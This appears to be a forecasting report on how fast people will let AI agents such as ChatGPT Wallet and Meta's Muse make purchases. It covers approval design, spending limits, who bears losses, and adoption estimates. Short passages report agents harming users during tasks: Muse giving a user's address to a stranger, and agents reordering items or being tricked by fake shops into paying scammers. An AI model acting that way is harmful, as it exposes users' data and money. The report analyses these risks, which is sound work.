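After a ChatGPT Wallet user approves a purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, the card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed. In a dispute, that record would help the user if the agent had bought something else, but it would weaken her case if she had approved the wrong item without reading the screen.

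A biometric scan proves who approved a purchase but doesn't prove that they understood it. The best evidence on careless approval still comes from coding, where Anthropic's testers rejected only about one in seven clearly dangerous commands. Wallet users may be more careful because they are spending their own money and see fewer requests, but there is no comparable evidence on purchases.

Even careless review can be worthwhile. Suppose reading an approval screen takes 15 seconds, worth about 8 cents at $20 an hour, and the agent gets 4% of purchases wrong. If a user catches only one in seven of those errors, reading the screen is still worth her time when a mistake would cost more than about $15. When a mistake would cost less, approval requests waste her time and may also lead her to approve expensive purchases by reflex.

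OpenAI seems to be moving towards asking people for approval less often. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company's plan to let people approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. This would allow Dots to reach the fourth level of delegation for purchases.

The design of spending limits would matter a great deal. An agent with a $50 limit per purchase could reorder the same $50 item ten times a day and spend $1,000 before its user noticed two days later. A weekly limit of $150 would stop it after three orders. Neither kind of limit works well for contracts like the household's internet deal, where each payment is small but the commitment is long.

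Permission also has to be easy to withdraw. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes Dots' new activity view, which lets people monitor, stop or redirect tasks, but this helps only if they look at it in time. In the United States, people who withdraw an agent's access to their bank account should also tell the bank, because once it knows the agent has no authority, they are no longer responsible in the same way for the agent's later transfers.

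### Who should bear the loss?

The best argument for guarantees is that they can make agent developers pay for mistakes they could prevent. Suppose an agent makes a million purchases a month, 2% of them are wrong, and each mistake costs $50. The average loss is only $1 per purchase, so no single shopper has much reason to investigate. A developer that had to refund the full $1 million each month would save $500,000 of it by halving the error rate.

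Existing rules often make someone other than the user or the agent's provider pay for an agent's mistake. Goodwin explains that when a credit card customer successfully disputes a purchase, the merchant usually bears the loss. A shoe shop can write a clearer returns policy, but it cannot fix the agent that ordered the wrong size. Large merchants may be able to pass the cost to the agent's provider by contract, while small ones have less bargaining power. If disputes become common, more shops may block agents, which would leave people with fewer places to use them.

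The main argument against guarantees is that they give users less reason to check an agent's work. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making a $500 mistake that a $2 check would prevent. Without a guarantee, a user who skips the check expects to lose $25, so she checks. If a guarantee covers 95% of the loss, she expects to lose only $1.25, so skipping the check saves her 75 cents on average but costs the guarantor an expected $23.75.

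Some users may also claim that the agent made a mistake when they have just changed their minds. Ashfords warns that useful automation could become unprofitable if providers had to pay for every unexpected result.

The first argument seems stronger for errors that users rarely catch, because little protection is lost if a guarantee leads them to check less. The second is stronger for errors that are obvious on the approval screen, such as a wrong size. A sensible guarantee would leave users with a small part of the losses from obvious errors. American Express's requirement that customers attempt a return does this to some extent, because returning an item takes effort.

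### Harms that no refund covers

A refund can return the price of a flight, but it can't make up for a wedding the passenger missed. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connection with only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket may be useless even if the agent followed every instruction.

Other harms don't involve a purchase that could be refunded. The Consumer Bankers Association describes an agent that tries to protect someone's credit score and damages it instead. An agent's provider might also keep financial or health data for longer than it needs to, or use the data for advertising. When Muse gave Matt Robb's address to a stranger, no payment company could have undone the disclosure. A payment company also couldn't undo an insulting email to an employer or a harmful change to when someone takes a medicine.

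Even a moderate harm of this kind can cancel the effect of a guarantee. In the internet dispute, the refund reduced the average cost of a failure to $60. If each failure also caused $100 of harm that the refund didn't cover, the expected loss would be $16, and the user would again be better off making the call herself. Guarantees are therefore likely to speed up delegation much more for purchases than for medical decisions or sensitive messages.

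## How fast will consequential delegation spread?

By December 2028, roughly 2.4% of American adults will buy something through an agent each month, and about 0.5% will let one spend money without approving each purchase. These are central estimates, and the second figure could easily be 0.1% or 2%. Most published forecasts sound far more optimistic, largely because they count purchases that AI only influenced.

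### The first Black Friday with Muse

Agents made fewer than 1% of US purchases between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, according to Ndidi Oteh, the head of Accenture's marketing and commerce business. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, adds that the payments company Adyen put agents at less than 0.5% of its transactions that weekend. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts the share much lower, at about one order in 6,150 (0.016%).

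Stripe, whose wallet Muse uses, recorded $20 million in agent orders. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) compares this with the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. The agent orders were equal to about 0.05% of that total.

That is very little, even for a three-month-old product. Agent orders averaged $218 on the network of Forter, a fraud-prevention company, so $20 million would be about 92,000 orders. Even if all of them came through Muse, that would be less than one order for every 100 of the 10 million people who had set it up by late October. Stripe may have missed some purchases, such as those Muse made with a card already saved on a shop's website.

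Growth has been fast, though. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many agent orders as in the previous year's peak season, and 16 times as many as in the first week of September. Muse came out on 8 September, so much of the increase probably reflects the one-time effect of its launch. Stripe's head of economic research said people who shop with agents seem to be coming back.

### What forecasters expect

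Oteh's forecast that agents will make about 10% of purchases around Cyber Monday in 2027 is almost certainly too high. It would require at least a tenfold increase from her own figure and a 200-fold increase from Stripe's. If people who shop with agents made half their purchases that way, one in five shoppers would have to be using agents within a year.

Other forecasts extend further ahead. Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) and EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) predict agents' or AI's share of US online sales. Tarre's *Agentic AI-facilitated spending to hit USD $3.35tn by 2030* (2026) reports a worldwide forecast by the marketing research company WARC and the media agency PHD. Meta, Mastercard and Forrester forecast numbers of people rather than amounts of money. The Paypers' *Mastercard one in ten shoppers to use AI by 2030* (2026) describes Mastercard's forecast, and Silberstein's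 *AI power shoppers will remain scant in 2027* (2026) describes Forrester's.

| Forecaster and date | What it counts | Forecast | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, December 2025 | US online sales that agents start, influence or complete | 15–25% by 2030 | Advises retailers |
| Mastercard, 2026 | Shoppers who use AI agents | 10% by 2030 | Sells payment services for agents |
| WARC and PHD, July 2026 | World consumer spending that agents facilitate | 1.3% in 2026, 3.8% in 2030 | Advise advertisers |
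| EMARKETER, September 2026 | US online sales driven by AI | 3% in 2026, 15% by 2030 | Sells market research |
| Meta, October 2026 | People using Muse | "Billions", with no date | Plans to take a fee on purchases |
| Forrester, December 2026 | Shoppers who shift towards agents in 2027 | 5%, mostly Gen Z | Sells market research |
| Oteh of Accenture, December 2026 | US purchases that agents make around Cyber Monday 2027 | About 10% | Advises brands on agents |

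State of AI's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* cites an estimate by the software company Salesforce that AI influenced $262 billion of the $1.29 trillion in worldwide online holiday sales in 2025, or about 20%. By that standard, the world was already within Bain's range for America in 2030 when Bain published it. But the 20% includes sales in which the shopper delegated nothing, such as when someone asks a chatbot which kettle to buy and then orders it herself.

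Activant Capital, an investment firm, quotes still larger estimates from Morgan Stanley ($190–385 billion for the United States in 2030) and McKinsey ($3–5 trillion for the world). Activant objects that such totals obscure where agents create enough value to change how people buy. It considers an agent that orders AA batteries useful, but says one that orders its user's next car is probably overstepping.

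None of these forecasts separates purchases that people approve from those that agents make without approval. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* summarises the panel's early forecasts, which include 15% of adults using AI companions by 2030 and 30% by 2040. Neither the panel nor the forecasting site Metaculus seems to have asked about personal agents.

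The panel's question closest to delegation was about AI use at work. The median expert expected AI to assist with 8% of US work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030, up from about 4% in 2025. Traders in a play-money prediction market, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, put the chance of a figure below 10% at 52%. The medians hide a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

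### How earlier forecasts turned out

A few forecasts have already come due, or nearly so.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 | About seven months late |
| OpenAI: 10% of weekly ChatGPT users on ChatGPT Agent | Missed by a wide margin |
| State of AI: a major retailer makes over 5% of online sales through agents' checkouts | Not met by July 2026 |
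| EMARKETER: sales through AI platforms in 2026 | Cut by about 4% after seven months |
| *AI 2027*: "stumbling" personal assistants in mid-to-late 2025 | Broadly correct |

OpenAI's first target was reasonable when ChatGPT was growing fastest. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million in October and 900 million the following February. It gained about 50 million users a month until October, a rate that would have brought it to 950 million by the end of 2025. Growth then halved to about 25 million a month. A forecaster who assumes Muse will keep growing as fast as it did in its first six weeks could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

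In *Retailers hold AI commerce advantage over ChatGPT* (2026), EMARKETER forecast $19.74 billion of sales through AI platforms in 2026 and slightly lowered its growth forecast for later years. It blamed the limits of shopping on platforms like ChatGPT and people's weak interest in having an agent buy for them. By September it was forecasting almost $50 billion, but that figure covered the broader category of "AI-driven commerce", so the two forecasts aren't directly comparable.

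*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, made the best forecast. It described agents sold as personal assistants that could order food but were unreliable. ChatGPT Agent came out that July and soon lost most of its users. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Kokotajlo and colleagues now publish forecasts of when AI will replace programmers at AI companies. Those forecasts are about capability rather than adoption.

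Forecasts of AI capability, by contrast, have tended to be too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of experts that opened on 20 April 2026. Their median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

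Five forecasts are too few to prove that people always overestimate adoption, and two of them were a company's own targets. But the contrast is a good reason not to infer from fast technical progress that delegation will spread fast.

### The case for fast adoption

Agents don't face many of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Nobody needs to buy a device. Muse is free for most people and works inside WhatsApp. Meta is building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion people "over the next few years", and expects Muse to become over ten times cheaper to run within a year. If that happens, Meta can afford to offer Muse to people who will rarely use it, including many who would never pay $20 a month.

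Better models should also make more tasks worth delegating. In the internet dispute, cutting the agent's chance of accepting a bad contract from 10% to 5% was enough to make delegation worthwhile. Many people could reach that point at about the same time, because an update reaches every user within days.

Younger people may also be more willing to delegate. In Mastercard research, 36% of teenagers and 24% of parents said they were likely to use a shopping assistant run entirely by AI. PYMNTS (2026) found that 49% of consumers interested in agents would delegate both routine purchases and large ones that need research. Bain compares agents to ride-hailing and home rental, which required people to trust strangers and quickly became normal.

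Bain's comparison is weaker than it looks because a passenger knows within half an hour whether a ride went well, while an agent's mistakes can stay hidden for months. The 49% figure also excludes everyone who isn't interested in agents.

### The case for slow adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it affects society. They build on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society while remaining subject to its usual constraints. Their examples of these constraints include resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

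This argument about organisations is a poor guide to how fast people will set up agents, because a household has no procurement department and a person can install Muse in a few minutes. It applies much better to how fast people will delegate consequential tasks, since these nearly always involve an organisation such as a bank, shop, insurer or clinic.

Some of those organisations already limit what agents can do. According to EMARKETER's *FAQ on agentic commerce* (2026), Amazon and Shopify restrict outside agents, and Walmart's guidelines stop agents from placing orders or taking users to the checkout page. The retailers want the sales that AI brings but fear losing customer data and advertising income. Despite her forecast for 2027, Oteh said that most companies were still using processes from 2023 and 2024.

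People may also not want the help. A marketing director quoted by Landymore said shopping isn't really a problem that needs solving, since many people enjoy it. This is a good objection to delegating clothes shopping, but not to delegating insurance renewals.

The following observations would help settle the disagreement more than another record score on a computer-use test, which wouldn't help because both sides expect rapid progress in AI models.

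| What to look for by the end of 2027 | Favours the fast case | Favours the slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of Stripe's payments over Black Friday weekend | Above 1% | Below 0.2% |
| Share of people with Muse who use it weekly | Holds steady as millions more join | Falls below a quarter |
| Amazon's and Walmart's rules | Outside agents can complete purchases | The restrictions remain |
| Agent purchases that people approved only in advance | A third or more | Under 5% |
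| Users' permissions after a much more reliable model arrives | Many loosen them within weeks | Most leave them alone |

The evidence so far suggests that people are quick to set up an agent but slow to let it buy things. Ten million people installed Muse in six weeks, but hardly any then used it to buy anything during the busiest shopping weekend of the year.

### A forecast in four steps

The share of adults who let an agent spend money without approval is the product of four other shares: the share of adults who set up an agent, the share of those who use it weekly, the share of weekly users who buy something through it in a given month, and the share of those buyers who skip approval at least once. The table gives estimates for American adults in December 2028. Each range should have an 80% chance of containing the true share.

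| Step | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up an agent | 15% | 30% | 60% | Muse reached about 3% in six weeks, and 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026 |
| Use it weekly | 27% | 40% | 60% | A quarter of people with Muse use it on a given day, but ChatGPT Agent lost three quarters of its weekly users |
| Let it spend | 10% | 20% | 40% | Meta's claim that over a quarter of users shop with Muse, reduced because of Stripe's low total |
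| Drop approval | 8% | 20% | 50% | In YouGov's April survey, 10% would let an agent spend over $25 unapproved and 24% would approve everything |

These 2028 shares are judgements informed by the sources. The last step is especially uncertain because it depends on what companies allow, including whether OpenAI goes ahead with advance approval in its wallet.

Multiplying the central values gives

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.0048

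or about 0.5% of adults, roughly 1.3 million people. Stopping after the third step gives the 2.4% who buy anything through an agent in a month.

Multiplying the four low values gives 0.03%, and multiplying the four high values gives 7.2%. That range is too wide, because all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by so much. Each range in the table runs from the central value divided by a factor k to the central value times k, where k is 2, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 for the four steps. If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the factor for the product is

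K = exp(√[(ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2.5)²]) = 4.1

The 80% range is then 0.12% to 2.0%.

The errors are probably not independent. A much more reliable agent would raise all four shares, and a scandal could lower all four. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors (on the log scale), K rises to 8.6 and the range widens to between 0.06% and 4%. But a rise in one share can also lower another. If 60% of adults set up an agent, many will be people who accepted a free offer and have little use for it, so the share using it weekly will be lower. A sensible range therefore lies between this wider range and the one that assumes independent errors.

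Better data on approval would help forecasters most. If errors are independent, knowing the fourth share exactly would lower K from 4.1 to 2.9, while knowing the first share exactly would lower it only to 3.4. Meta could publish the current share of purchases that users approve individually, which would be a far better starting point than a survey.

Many unapproved purchases will be too small to matter. If 30% of people who stop requiring approval let their agents make at least one payment of $200 or more in a month, 0.14% of adults, or about 400,000 people, will be delegating consequential payments at the fourth level. The 30% is an assumption, because average order size doesn't show how many orders are that large.

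### How the gap between younger and older adults could develop

The Bass model can show how a gap between age groups might grow and shrink over a longer period. In this illustration, adoption means having ever let an agent make a consequential purchase, with or without approval. The assumed values are p = 0.03, q = 0.5 and a ceiling of 70% for younger adults, and p = 0.01, q = 0.4 and a ceiling of 40% for older adults.

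| Years after launch | Younger adults | Older adults | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 2% | 10 |
| 5 | 30% | 6% | 24 |
| 9 | 61% | 20% | 41 |
| 10 | 64% | 24% | 41 |
| 15 | 70% | 37% | 33 |
| 20 | 70% | 40% | 30 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded figures.)

The gap is widest in about year nine and then slowly narrows to 30 points, the difference between the two ceilings. A survey in year five would show the gap growing quickly, and a journalist might reasonably but wrongly conclude that older people would keep falling further behind.

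The lag between younger and older adults also grows, from about four years at 13% to almost seven years at 30%. Older adults never reach 50%. A forecaster who assumed a constant four-year lag from early data would overestimate how quickly older adults reach higher levels.

Changing a ceiling multiplies that group's adoption by the same factor in every year, but it can change the gap a great deal.

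| Ceilings (younger, older) | Gap in year 5 | Gap in year 10 | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 40% | 24 | 41 | 30 |
| 70%, 70% | 20 | 23 | 0 |
| 70%, 20% | 27 | 52 | 50 |
| 50%, 40% | 16 | 22 | 10 |

In the second row, older adults eventually become as willing to delegate as younger ones, but the gap still peaks at 29 points between years seven and eight. So a large gap is weak evidence that older people will never delegate. In year five, the gaps in the first three rows differ by only seven points, although the final gaps range from zero to 50.

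A widely publicised failure could slow adoption or permanently lower its maximum level. For example, three years after launch, criminals might use fake shops to trick thousands of agents into paying them. Such a fraud is plausible. Ami Badani, the chief marketing officer of the chip designer Arm, cited a report that scammers ran one in five of the 4,000 new shopping websites that appeared in the first eight days of November 2026.

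| What the failure does | Younger, year 5 | Older, year 5 | Younger, year 10 | Older, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 6% | 64% | 24% |
| Halves p and q in both groups for a year | 25% | 5% | 63% | 22% |
| Halves them for a year among younger adults and stops adoption for two years among older adults | 25% | 2% | 63% | 15% |
| Permanently lowers older adults' ceiling to 25% | 30% | 5% | 64% | 17% |

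Halving both rates for a year delays the curve by six months, which makes little difference by year ten. The other two shocks reduce delegation among older adults much more. Their effects differ in year five but are similar in year ten. After that, delegation keeps growing towards 40% if the shock only paused it, but stops at 25% under the other shock.

The history of online banking slightly favours a temporary shock, since the 2005 pause ended within two years. But bank customers had more legal protection than many agent users will have. The calculation also leaves out people who stop using agents after the failure, so it probably understates the short-term damage.

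### Predictions to the end of 2028

The predictions and probabilities in this table are this report's own. They apply to the United States unless stated otherwise. Surveys should ask about the previous 30 days unless the table gives another period.

| Prediction | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents make at least 10% of online purchases over Black Friday weekend | November 2027 | 2% |
| Agents account for at least 1% of Stripe's payments by value over that weekend | November 2027 | 20% |
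| OpenAI lets wallet users approve purchases in advance, within limits | December 2027 | 85% |
| Meta reports a billion monthly Muse users worldwide | December 2028 | 10% |
| At least 30% of adults have set up a personal agent | December 2028 | 50% |
| At least 2% of adults let an agent spend without approving the purchase | December 2028 | 15% |
| More adults let an agent buy groceries or household goods unapproved than travel | December 2028 | 80% |
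| At least 5% of adults had an agent dispute a bill or claim a refund in the past year, at any level above advice | December 2028 | 40% |
| At least 3% of adults let an agent send messages to other people unapproved | December 2028 | 35% |
| Adults aged 30 to 49 are more likely than those under 30 to have bought something through an agent | December 2028 | 65% |
| At least 1% of people aged 65 or over let an agent complete a consequential payment unapproved | December 2028 | 4% |
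| Meta or OpenAI offers an agent that changes the dose or timing of a medicine without anyone's approval | December 2028 | 5% |

Some of these forecasts differ from those of other forecasters. The 2% in the first row contradicts Oteh's forecast for Cyber Monday 2027. Forrester expects the move to agents to be led mostly by Gen Z, and Mastercard's figures for teenagers support that. But Gen Z were warier than Millennials of letting an agent use their card, and people in their thirties and forties have more errands and more money. Oteh expects travel to move first, because booking sites have taught people to accept recommendations, followed by products like paper towels. That order is plausible for purchases that people approve. It is less plausible when agents buy without approval, because a wrong flight costs far more than the wrong paper towels.

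The prediction about people aged 65 or over will be the hardest to check. In February 2026, they were about a third as likely as all adults to use a chatbot daily. If the same ratio holds for unapproved consequential payments, about 0.05% of them, or one person in 2,000, will be making such payments in December 2028. A survey of 1,000 older Americans would probably find nobody doing so. It could still show that the share was below 1%, but estimating the share would require records from Meta, OpenAI or the banks.
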